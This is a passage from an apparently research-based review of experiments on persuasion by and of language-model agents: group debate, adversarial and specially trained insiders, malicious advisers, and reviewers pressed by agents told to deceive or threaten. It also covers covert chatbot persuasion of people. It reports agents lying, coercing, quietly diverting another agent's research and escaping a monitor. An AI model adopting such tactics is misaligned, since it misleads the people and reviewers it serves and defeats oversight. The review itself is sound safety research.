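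Batra and colleagues measured where real groups fall between these extremes. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' scores. If one agent's score has variance σ², the average of three has variance σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3, while the average of *n* independent scores has variance σ²/*n*. Setting these equal gives the number of independent voters that the group is worth:

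$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Some correlation is inevitable, because all agents tend to fail on hard questions. The researchers therefore compared debate with reflection on questions where the agents had disagreed at first. After twelve rounds, three agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters if they had reflected, but only 1.02 to 1.07 if they had debated, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9.

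This matters because the agents mostly converged on what most of them already believed, whether or not it was true. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When the initial majority was wrong, debating groups of Qwen and Llama agents unanimously adopted its answer 76% of the time. With reflection, the figures were 54% and 43%.

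Disagreement in a vote can warn of an error, and a unanimous error gives no such warning. This makes no difference if the system reports only the winning answer, but a developer might send split votes to a person for review and let unanimous ones through. After debate, the Qwen groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about nine in ten of their errors would have passed without review. Recording a vote before the debate would preserve the warning.

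Debate increased unanimity most on questions with no correct answer. For Qwen, unanimity rose by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy questions. Someone who saw only the final answers might think that the three agents had independently reached the same moral view.

### One adversary in the group

If honest groups can talk themselves into mistakes, an adversarial member should be able to do more harm. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by instructing one of three agents to defend a wrong answer over three rounds. The group's accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%. Part of that drop would occur without any persuasion, because the adversary controls one of the three votes, so the change from the first vote to the last is a better measure of persuasion. Between those votes, GPT-3.5 groups lost 20 to 30 points, while results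 for GPT-4o groups ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a single adversary reduced accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Letting a model retrieve documents, which is meant to make its answers more reliable, could make the adversary's flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the documents matched the question poorly.

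Neither study found that more agents or more rounds reliably limited the damage. The Friedkin–Johnsen model would explain this if the other agents gave the adversaries' opinions as much weight in larger groups as in smaller ones.

### One decision-maker and five peers

In a debate, an adversary influences an agent both directly and through other agents it has already persuaded. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, removed the indirect influence by having a single agent read one message from each of five peers and then decide. Some peers were adversaries that all argued for the same wrong answer, and the rest answered honestly.

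Most of the six main models coped with one or two adversaries, but their accuracy dropped sharply at three, when the adversaries became the majority. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku declined earlier and more gradually. The table shows results for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini on questions from a test of social bias. Each question comes with a short passage about two people. The passage contains the answer to half of the questions, and the correct response to the rest is that the answer can't be determined from the passage.

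| Adversaries | GPT-4o, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer in passage | GPT-4o, answer unknown | o4-mini, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% | 47% | 55% |
| 5 | 52% | 72% | 24% | 28% |

Both models used their own judgement, since an agent that only counted its peers' answers would have been wrong every time it faced three adversaries. But GPT-4o gave the wrong answer almost half the time when all five peers were adversaries, even though the passage contained the correct answer. Reasoning helped o4-mini when the passage contained the answer. When it didn't, o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o against three adversaries and only slightly better against four or five. It may be harder to insist that the answer can't be known than to point to a sentence in the passage that gives it.

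The researchers then varied the adversaries' ability by using different models. With three Qwen2.5-7B adversaries, a Qwen2.5-7B decision-maker had 30% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark with up to ten options per question. With three larger Qwen2.5-14B adversaries, its accuracy was 23%. GPT-4o is generally more capable than either, but as an adversary it reduced accuracy only to 25%. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model may find arguments from its own family more persuasive, which would be a concern for the many systems that use copies of one model. On the social bias questions, however, GPT-4o was the more effective adversary.

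A longer argument could make a single adversary more effective. When Qwen2.5-14B made the decision and the passage contained the answer, lengthening the adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered accuracy by about ten points. The honest peers kept to one sentence, so the adversary may have gained as much from standing out as from writing more. On MMLU-Pro, length made almost no difference to this model.

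The style of argument had less consistent effects. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion gave three adversaries no extra influence over Qwen2.5-7B, and sometimes reduced their influence. These appeals had more effect on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, especially appeals to expertise and logic on MMLU-Pro. On the social bias questions, all three styles lowered its accuracy by up to seven points when the passage did not contain the answer, but had no effect when it did.

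These results probably overstate how much models defer to their peers. The decision-maker was instructed to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reasons, and it didn't answer alone first. It might reasonably have assumed that its job was to summarise the group's opinion. The drops are more worrying for systems that use one model to combine others' advice, since their developers might write very similar instructions.

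### A trained insider

Ju and colleagues trained a model specifically to mislead, whereas the adversaries so far were ordinary models instructed to do so. This insider had four billion parameters and joined three honest agents that used the larger Qwen3.5-9B. After three rounds on MMLU-Pro questions, the honest agents' accuracy had fallen from 69% to 25%. The insider's own vote didn't count, so it can't explain the drop. The honest agents must have given up more than 60% of the right answers they would otherwise have given, even if they corrected none of their errors.

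The researchers tested five earlier attacks on the same agents. Versions of Amayuelas's and Kraidia's attacks left accuracy at 58% and 56%. The strongest attack, which reduced accuracy to 43%, used a persuader that Bozdag, Acikgoz, Tur and Hakkani-Tür had trained to change a single model's answers. A persuader trained on one target can therefore also persuade a group, although training on a group works better.

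Part of the new insider's advantage may come from familiarity, because Ju and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Pro questions and on records of the same kind of group. Bozdag and colleagues had trained their persuader on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The two were about equally effective on 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen, when each sent a single short message per round. Ju and colleagues' persuader reduced accuracy from 66% to 26%, and Bozdag and colleagues' reduced it to 29%.

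A separate model read each debate and tried to identify the insider. It succeeded in 13% of debates, compared with 27% to 60% for the earlier attacks. The insider both persuaded the honest majority and escaped identification in 68.5% of debates. The monitor's accusations would be weak evidence anyway, because it also named a culprit in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker. A more persuasive attacker is therefore not necessarily easier to detect, and an operator can't assume that a monitor will notice the most damaging one.

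The insider also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four question sets it had not been trained on, covering misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine. It kept about nine tenths of its effect when the researchers reworded the honest agents' instructions. However, one of the three honest agents had instructions that made it suggestible, so a group without such an agent might resist better.

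Ju and colleagues also trained an insider for a different task, in which three honest agents start at random positions on a line and try to meet at one point within ten rounds. The agents succeeded in 46% of games without an attack and 14% with the insider. No position is more correct than another, so the insider sabotaged coordination rather than replacing a sound answer with a worse one. Persuasive messages account for only part of the effect. An attacker that always moved to the end of the line farthest from the others reduced success to 24%, about two thirds of the insider's effect.

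This second insider was less consistent against other models. Against four of six models, it was the strongest attack the researchers tried, and it cut Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 96% to 21%. But Gemma-3-12B still succeeded in 75% of games, about as often as it did against simpler attackers. The insider also remained effective against groups of four to eight honest agents. Even after 50 rounds, the groups' success rate was 15 to 29 percentage points lower than without the insider.

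The insider's position in the network mattered roughly as the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. At the centre of a star, the insider reduced the success rate from 24% to 2%. When it was at the edge and a stubborn honest agent was at the centre, the group succeeded slightly more often than before. A stubborn central agent helps in this game because it gives the others a fixed position to converge on, but in a debate it would help only if it was right.

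### Debates with a model as judge

Unlike Ko and colleagues' decision-maker, which could follow a majority, a judge that hears one debater on each side must decide from the arguments and its own knowledge. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* studies this setting with questions from TruthfulQA, using the same model as the truthful debater, the lying debater and the judge. The study covers five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and varies argument length from 30 to 300 words.

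Even the smaller models could produce false arguments that the judge preferred to the truth, and the judge was often highly confident in its choice. The study's main measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, reflects both how often the judge chose the falsehood and how confident it was. Confidence matters because a system could refer doubtful verdicts to a person, as it could with split votes, but this safeguard fails when the judge is confident and wrong.

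The experiment tests the judge rather than debate as a method of oversight. Each debater spoke only once, so the truthful one could not refute its confident opponent, and the case for debate depends on such refutations. The experiment does show that if a developer keeps the judge but leaves out the rebuttals, the system can reward confidence, which a liar can express as easily as an honest debater.

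### Model size, assigned adversaries and answer keys

Most of the models in these experiments are small and open, partly because researchers can inspect and retrain them with little compute. Batra and colleagues could not have made all their internal measurements on a closed model. The exceptions, such as GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, are well behind the best current systems. Newer models may resist their peers better, just as GPT-6 Luna resisted mistaken users better than smaller models did. But newer models would also be more persuasive, and Ju and colleagues' insider misled agents with more than twice as many parameters as it had. Testing newer targets against older persuaders would therefore overstate how well newer models resist their peers.

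The researchers also assigned the adversaries their role, so they could measure how much damage a dishonest agent does once it is in the group, but not how often an agent would turn against its group without being told to. The adversaries had an unusually simple goal, which was to defend one wrong answer from start to finish. A real insider could behave well for months and argue for a bad decision only when it mattered. Its track record, the cue that Batra and colleagues' models weighted most heavily, would then be misleading.

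Answer keys let researchers count errors, but they also limit the experiments to questions that somebody has already settled. Groups of agents are more useful for unsettled questions, where a mistaken consensus is harder to notice. In most of these experiments, the agents also had no private evidence. People often hold meetings to pool facts that only some of them know, and debate among models might be much more valuable in that situation. It might also be more dangerous, because an agent can't check a claim about a document that only the speaker has read.

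## Experiments with agents that take advice, review work or negotiate

A persuader can talk an agent into taking an action as well as giving an answer. Once the agent has sent a payment or merged code, correcting its belief doesn't undo the damage. Test scores also don't capture how much the damage varies. Paying slightly too much for a used car costs far less than paying for one that doesn't exist.

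An action depends on more than the facts. Suppose a code reviewer thinks a submission has a flaw with probability *q*, that the flaw would do damage *D*, and that delaying the release would cost *C*. Approval makes sense if

$$qD < C$$

A persuader who can't change the reviewer's estimate of *q* can still argue that the flaw is harmless or that the delay is expensive.

An agent's statements are also a poor guide to its actions. In the customer-support study by Basta and colleagues, for example, Llama 3.3 70B never made an unauthorised change, although it had readily abandoned correct exam answers. Researchers studying agents therefore have to record the actions themselves, such as purchases or approvals.

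### Advice from a hidden adversary

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models three kinds of task. In four web-navigation tasks, the model followed links between pages copied from real websites, looking for a virus-free download of a pirated video game. In ten shopping tasks, it chose among four listings for the same item, one of them a real scam that Facebook Marketplace or Kijiji later removed. In ten coding tasks, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely fixed a security hole.

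Each agent first worked alone, then with suggestions from another model, GPT-5. This adviser had the same information as the agent, plus the right answer. It also had hidden instructions either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice, sometimes towards the worst one.

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. With malicious advice, success fell from 79% to 29% in web navigation, from 68% to 22% in shopping, and from 67% to 41% in coding. The shopping agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than picking one of the four listings at random, which would have found the best deal 25% of the time.

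| Model | Alone | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser | Share of honest advisers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% | 93% |

The last column follows from the other three. If honest advice adds *G* points, malicious advice costs *L* points, and a share *s* of advisers are honest, then listening to advice pays only when *sG* is greater than (1 − *s*)*L*, or equivalently when

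$$s > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

On average across the six models, about two-thirds of advisers would have to be honest for an agent to do better by listening to them than by ignoring them all. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share is over 90%, because the model lost about as much to bad advice as the others did but gained almost nothing from good advice. The required shares would probably be higher in practice. Although a real scammer knows which listing is the scam, an honest adviser rarely knows the best answer every time, so honest advice would usually help less than it did here.

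Success without advice did not predict success with a malicious adviser. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved every web-navigation task alone but only a quarter with malicious advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task type, the correlation was 0.28, which could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.25). With only 18 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that skill and resistance are unrelated. The safer conclusion is that a developer can't infer resistance from a good score without advice.

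The agents had useful judgements about the advice they received but often didn't use them when deciding what to do, so failure to recognise bad advice was not the main cause of their mistakes. Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate each recommended action from −1 (would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). Ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious recommendations and 0.54 for benevolent ones, and every model rated the malicious ones lower. The researchers' "vigilance harness", which obtains such a rating separately and weighs it before the agent acts, recovered most of the lost performance.

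They attribute the failure to naive trust and suggest that this trust may come from training on human feedback, but they did not test this. Poor evaluation may still explain part of the failure. Claude Opus 4.8 rated malicious recommendations only slightly negatively, at −0.17 on average. Gemini 3.6 Flash distinguished the two kinds of advice best and also lost the least to malicious advice. Averages also can't show how often an agent followed a recommendation it would have rated as bad.

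The results for individual models are rough because there were so few tasks, and a single web-navigation task can change a model's score by up to 25 points. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 75% to zero in web navigation but only from 70% to 60% in coding. The overall pattern is more reliable, because success fell in all 18 combinations. The effect was weaker in an extra test with ten Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto goals. Malicious advice lowered success there by 20 points on average, and two of the six models did no worse with it.

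### Reviewers under pressure

Robinson and colleagues' agents could ignore their adviser without penalty, but in Smith and colleagues' experiments, the persuader needed the target's approval or cooperation and kept arguing for it.

In three of the five settings, a reviewer has written rules to apply. One is the code review described earlier. In the other two, a compliance agent checks a proposed product feature against a policy based on EU data-protection law, and a methodology reviewer checks a scientific report on impulsiveness in dogs against the study's registered plan. Every proposal has grounds for rejection. For example, the report omits an analysis that the plan required but states that there were no deviations.

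Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took turns as the persuader. The target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini or Google's Gemma 4 31B. The researchers told the persuader to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs in which it only presented the proposal and accepted the decision. The three review settings and a scheduling task produced over 52,000 usable transcripts.

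| Instruction to the persuader | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals, runs that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 19 points | 18 points |
| Deceive | 31 points | 36 points |
| Coerce | 6 points | 15 points |

The last column leaves out runs in which the persuader refused or used a forbidden method, such as lying when told only to persuade. Excluding these runs changes the coercion result most, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. The exclusion can distort the comparison because the remaining runs may differ in other ways. The effect of attempted coercion is roughly 6 to 10 points under an alternative estimate that avoids this problem.

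Part of each increase may come from repetition. Without an instruction to influence, a run ended at the reviewer's first decision, whereas a persuader could continue after a rejection until the reviewer had sent four messages. If a reviewer had an independent 5% chance of approving a bad proposal each time, four decisions would raise the total to

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$$

an increase of about 14 points without any effective argument. Repetition probably didn't matter that much in practice. Coercing agents had the same extra chances, and their instruction produced no detectable increase in the data-protection setting. But the experiment can't separate the force of an argument from the opportunity to try again.

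### False claims and threats

Of the transcripts from runs with the instruction to persuade, 57% contained a false claim, so the instruction did not isolate honest persuasion. The transcripts with false claims accounted for 62% of the approvals, only slightly more than their share of the runs, and the effect was still 18 points without them. Arguments without a detected falsehood therefore seem to have worked about as well, though they weren't necessarily honest, because the graders did not count unverifiable claims.

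When persuaders were told to deceive, reviewers approved 43% of proposals when the transcript contained a false claim and 27% when it did not. The gap was large in the data-protection setting (48% against 16%) but nearly absent in code review (48% against 44%), where many of the approvals without a false claim rested partly on unverifiable claims about the deployed software. The researchers did not assign false claims at random, so persuaders that lied may also have argued differently.

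Asking the persuaders afterwards would not have reliably found the lies. In the deception runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted to making false claims in all of its transcripts that contained them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 18% of its own. Some of the unacknowledged claims may have been honest errors.

Reviewers handled threats much better. The coercing agents had tools to file complaints against the reviewer or endanger a named person's career, and the reviewer received an alert when an agent used one. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they identified the coercion in 80% of cases and stated in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment. In their approval messages, reviewers never gave a threat as the reason.

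Threats also had little to do with success. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in the review settings, but when instructed to coerce, it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in all of their runs and won approval less often than either.

Nearly every approval after a threat came at the reviewer's first reply or after the persuader had also argued its case. The arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewer, or they may have given it a respectable reason to give in to the threat, as often happens in coercion between people and between states. The reviewers' written explanations can't settle this, because models' accounts of what changed their decisions aren't always accurate.

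The reviewers' instructions may also explain some of their resistance. Under the code-review policy, urgency, business pressure and consequences for the organisation were irrelevant to the severity of a flaw. No comparable instruction can specify which factual claims to disbelieve. Reviewers can recognise a threat from its wording, but they have to check a plausible claim to find out whether it is false. Testing them only with open pressure could therefore give a developer false confidence in their resistance to persuasion.

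### Agents of equal rank

In Smith and colleagues' scheduling task, two assistants arranged a one-hour meeting for their users. Each assistant saw only its own user's calendar. One slot suited both users, but each user's preferred slot clashed with something important to the other. Agents that were not instructed to exert influence almost always found the compromise slot.

| Instruction | Persuader's preferred slot | Compromise acceptable to its user | No meeting |
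|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Persuade | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| Deceive | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Coerce | 54% | 2% | 45% |

The agent got its preferred slot far more often when told to persuade, but so many negotiations failed that its average result did not improve. With the preferred slot scored as 1, an acceptable slot as 0.5 and anything else as 0, its average was 0.51 both with and without the instruction to persuade. Deception raised the average to 0.78. The coercion figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers mistakenly limited those negotiations to 8 messages instead of 12 and told the coercing agent not to compromise.

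The targets also differed widely, which the table doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the persuader's preferred slot in under 1% of negotiations with a persuading agent, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted it in 62%. Sonnet offered a slot that suited both users in 94% of its negotiations with the persuader, but the persuader often held out, and 62% ended without a meeting. Refusing the persuader's preferred slot protected Sonnet's user from a clash but not from ending up without a meeting, which also depended on the other agent.

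Sonnet was much more vulnerable to deception, accepting the persuader's preferred slot in 53% of the runs that involved it. Sonnet could not see the other user's calendar, so it had no direct way to check false claims about it. Debates over shared exam questions do not cover this situation, in which only one party has the evidence.

The last setting tested whether one agent could divert another's research. Two agents studied how a weaker model can train a stronger one, and communicated only by posting findings to a shared forum. One secretly tried to make the other abandon its line of research. This raised the rate at which the target changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both persuader and target.

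The persuader had no opportunity to threaten anyone, and the researchers found few fabricated claims, so selective reporting and framing appear to have been enough to move the target. Both are hard to prohibit, because researchers have to decide which results to report and how to interpret them. The size of the harm is less clear, because a separate model judged whether the target had moved towards the persuader's direction, which isn't necessarily a worse one, and the proposed alternatives were recognisable research ideas. The experiment still shows that an agent can lose control of its research agenda without approving a formal request.

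### Why one opponent is not enough

When scheduling, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never accepted a persuading agent's preferred slot, but it readily changed its research direction when the persuader was a copy of itself. Models' effectiveness as persuaders also varied by setting. Smith and colleagues found no clear ranking of persuasive ability across the review settings, but in the research forum, GPT-5.4 had little or no detectable effect, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had large effects on at least two of the three targets.

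Pairs differ in whether the persuader refuses the instruction or gives up early, and in whether the target has a policy that settles the matter or needs to use its own judgement. A target that refuses the persuader's demand can make the persuader look ineffective in one task and end up in a damaging deadlock in another. Some of the differences in results are also noise, because each pair had only enough runs to reliably detect effects of about 13 to 25 points or more. A developer who tests an agent against one persuader in one setting therefore learns little about how it will behave with another.

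### A game in which the target should never pay

*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) measures persuasion and resistance in the same models through the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game. One model plays a fundraiser or salesperson, and the other, the target, tries to keep an imaginary $100 lottery win. They exchange messages for up to ten turns. A third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then counts how much money the target has committed to pay immediately, excluding vague agreement, conditional offers and promises to pay later.

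Eight models played each other as both persuader and target over 280 games. Targets lost about 20% of their money on average, but GPT-5.2 lost only 4% and Mistral's older Mixtral 8×7B lost 37%. GPT-5.2 was the best at resisting but ranked fifth at persuading, and DeepSeek V3.2, the best persuader, ranked fifth at resisting.

The rank correlation between persuasive skill and resistance was 0.33, from which the researchers conclude that the two abilities are distinct. Eight models are too few to establish this. With *p* = 0.42, the result is compatible with no relationship or a strong one, and the ordinary linear correlation in the same data was 0.63. The top six persuaders also had very similar ratings, so different results in a few games could have changed their order. Persuasive skill doesn't guarantee resistance, but the study doesn't show how closely the two are related across models generally.

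DeepSeek V3.2 took the most money from each of its seven opponents, whereas Smith and colleagues found no persuader that was best everywhere. The difference may arise because Sakhawat and Sadab used a single scenario in which about 94% of the payments were donations, so a persuader good at asking for donations would do well against every opponent. The choice of persuader still mattered for weaker targets. The share of its money that Alibaba's Qwen3 Next lost varied by 41 percentage points depending on the persuader, while GPT-5.2's losses varied by only 10.

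Targets that asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money, and those that flatly refused tended to keep slightly less. This fits the idea of vigilance, since asking for evidence tests the source without accepting or rejecting the request. But the correlation doesn't show that asking for proof caused the better result. Targets may have refused more often in games where the persuader pressed harder or where they had already paid. The persuaders also had no genuine credentials to show, so a request for proof could delay payment indefinitely.

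A more basic limit is that giving money was always a mistake in this game, so a target could earn a perfect score by refusing every request, even from real charities. The game therefore measures reluctance to concede (bias) but not the ability to tell a deserving request from a fraudulent one (sensitivity). Robinson and colleagues' design comes closer to testing the full criterion because it includes advice that the agent ought to take.

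### Models as legal decision tools

A court also has to respond to good arguments without simply favouring the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Suttle and Lillis then presented pairs of opposing arguments, each written by a different model, to 20 judge set-ups. These were ten pairs of models or settings that differed mainly in how much they reasoned.

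Because the cases had no agreed right answer, the researchers measured how much the verdict depended on who was arguing. If two advocates meet *n* times before a judge and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ times, the judge's persuadability is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

The advocates' sides were assigned at random, so the merits of the cases should roughly even out. The score is 0 if both advocates won equally often and 0.5 if one of them always won. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won up to about 90% of the time.

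A low score can mean that the judge has formed its own view of the case, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Two further tests help distinguish these explanations. In one, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the judge first decided the case without any arguments and then saw only an argument for the opposite side.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
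|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano looks almost as independent as GPT-5.1 in the first column, but reversing the order changed more than half of its verdicts, slightly more than if it had tossed a coin each time. It also usually accepted whichever side it heard alone, while GPT-5.1 mostly kept its view in both tests. A developer who looked only for low persuadability could therefore choose a judge that was close to guessing. Across all 20 set-ups, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. In almost every set-up, this was more than the verdicts varied when the models decided the same cases without arguments.

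The form of the conversation also affected how often the models changed their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it saw the facts and an opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but 55% when the conversation included its original verdict and the same kind of argument came as the user's reply. The argument alone can't explain this difference, which looks like sycophancy towards a user who disagrees. GPT-5.1 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, changing 17% of its verdicts in the fresh prompt and 11% in the conversation. Hearing two opposing advocates removes much of the pressure to agree, since the judge has no single user to please.

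Some of the advocates' influence came from legal content. In all eight contests between two copies of the same model, the copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often, though usually by a small margin. The judge models' preferences only partly matched those of two law graduates. Like the judge models, both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the judge models found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so their preferences aren't a firm standard.

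These results show that the same facts can lead to different outcomes depending on the quality of the advocate or the order of the arguments, but they can't establish how often persuasion made a verdict worse. Order has no legal significance, so any dependence on it is a defect. It is harder to say how much a better advocate should be able to help a client, and human courts face the same question.

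### How realistic the tests are

Almost all the persuaders were instructed to influence the target, so the experiments measure what agents can do rather than how often they would do it without instructions. The distinction is less clear in *AREG*, where models playing a friendly fundraiser invented people, organisations and stories of distress without being told to lie. A deployed sales agent could have similar instructions and no intention of committing fraud.

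Smith and colleagues asked six people with experience of product management, compliance or policy to assess the data-protection setting. The six found it realistic for an operations team to press a compliance officer for approval. But they doubted that anyone would knowingly submit a proposal that broke the rules, because people usually believe that their own proposals comply or fall into a grey area. None of their organisations had automated this kind of review. Sincere colleagues with weak proposals may therefore be a more common danger than agents with a secret plan, and these experiments provide less evidence about such colleagues.

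The models might also have detected that they were being tested. This could make a persuader behave better than it would in deployment, or worse if it treated the test as having no real consequences. Smith and colleagues did not control for either possibility. In Robinson and colleagues' study, some models, including Grok 4.5, refused certain tasks unless the prompt presented them as a game, and an agent that treats a task as a game may take more risks than one spending a customer's money.

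Targets often had little chance to check what they were told. Robinson and colleagues' coding agents couldn't run the code they were choosing between, and their shoppers couldn't contact a seller or inspect an item. Smith and colleagues' reviewers had reasoning switched off in the three review settings, and earlier experiments suggest reasoning makes a target somewhat harder to mislead. Deployed agents with better tools and more time to think might be misled less often.

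However, being able to check the work was not enough to protect agents from persuasion. The code reviewers in Smith and colleagues' experiment could run security tests that exposed the flaw, yet persuasion raised approvals more in code review than in either of the other review settings. One of the two flaws made login tokens predictable, and the other made some invoices wrong by a cent. A test can show that an invoice is wrong, but the reviewer still has to decide whether a one-cent error justifies stopping a release, and the persuader can argue that it doesn't.

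## Experiments in which people are persuaded

A developer can't retrain a person who takes an AI system's advice, so the person and the system have to be robust as a pair. The pair passes the test if the person, after hearing the advice, keeps sound decisions and corrects unsound ones.

Suppose someone decides correctly with probability *p*, and let *F* and *H* again be the rates at which they concede to bad and good arguments. The system argues against a correct decision with probability *a* and against an incorrect one with probability *b*. If the person changes a decision only when the system argues against it, they end up right with probability

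$$p(1-aF) + (1-p)bH$$

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on their own, and is persuaded by half of the bad arguments they hear and three quarters of the good ones. With an AI system that argues for the correct side 90% of the time, they end up right 84% of the time. That falls to 30% if the system always argues for the wrong side. A person who is easy to sway can therefore do well with a system's help, but only while the system is honest and competent.

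### Openly persuasive conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI can be in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models raised agreement by 13 to 14 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 5 points for randomly recruited members of the public, 7 for professional canvassers, and 8 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters' effect rose to 10 points after they practised against the AI that had outperformed them.

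The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message with no delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all conditions, persuaders who made more claims moved opinion further. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Models have a similar weakness, since filler text persuaded them almost as well as real reasoning.

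The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Donating to charity is not a mistake, so the result shows influence over behaviour rather than harm.

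Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. Temporary persuasion can still do harm if the person votes or spends money before it fades.

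### Covert persuasion in everyday use

People rarely use chatbots to have their politics challenged. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic threat, in which a company quietly instructs its chatbot to push a view. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

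The researchers translated the results into a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

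One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic topics. Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. Among participants who did hear the chatbot's case because of the instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

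Timing probably widened the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert arguments' effect was 0.099. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this figure as causal, because participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group, but it is consistent with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed.

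Even with this restrained effort at persuasion, participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The experiment doesn't set an upper limit on how persuasive such a chatbot could be, because a company could train a model to persuade more effectively than a written instruction does. It also provides little evidence about advice that people ask for. The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, which someone who asks where to invest has already given.

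### Talking people into false beliefs

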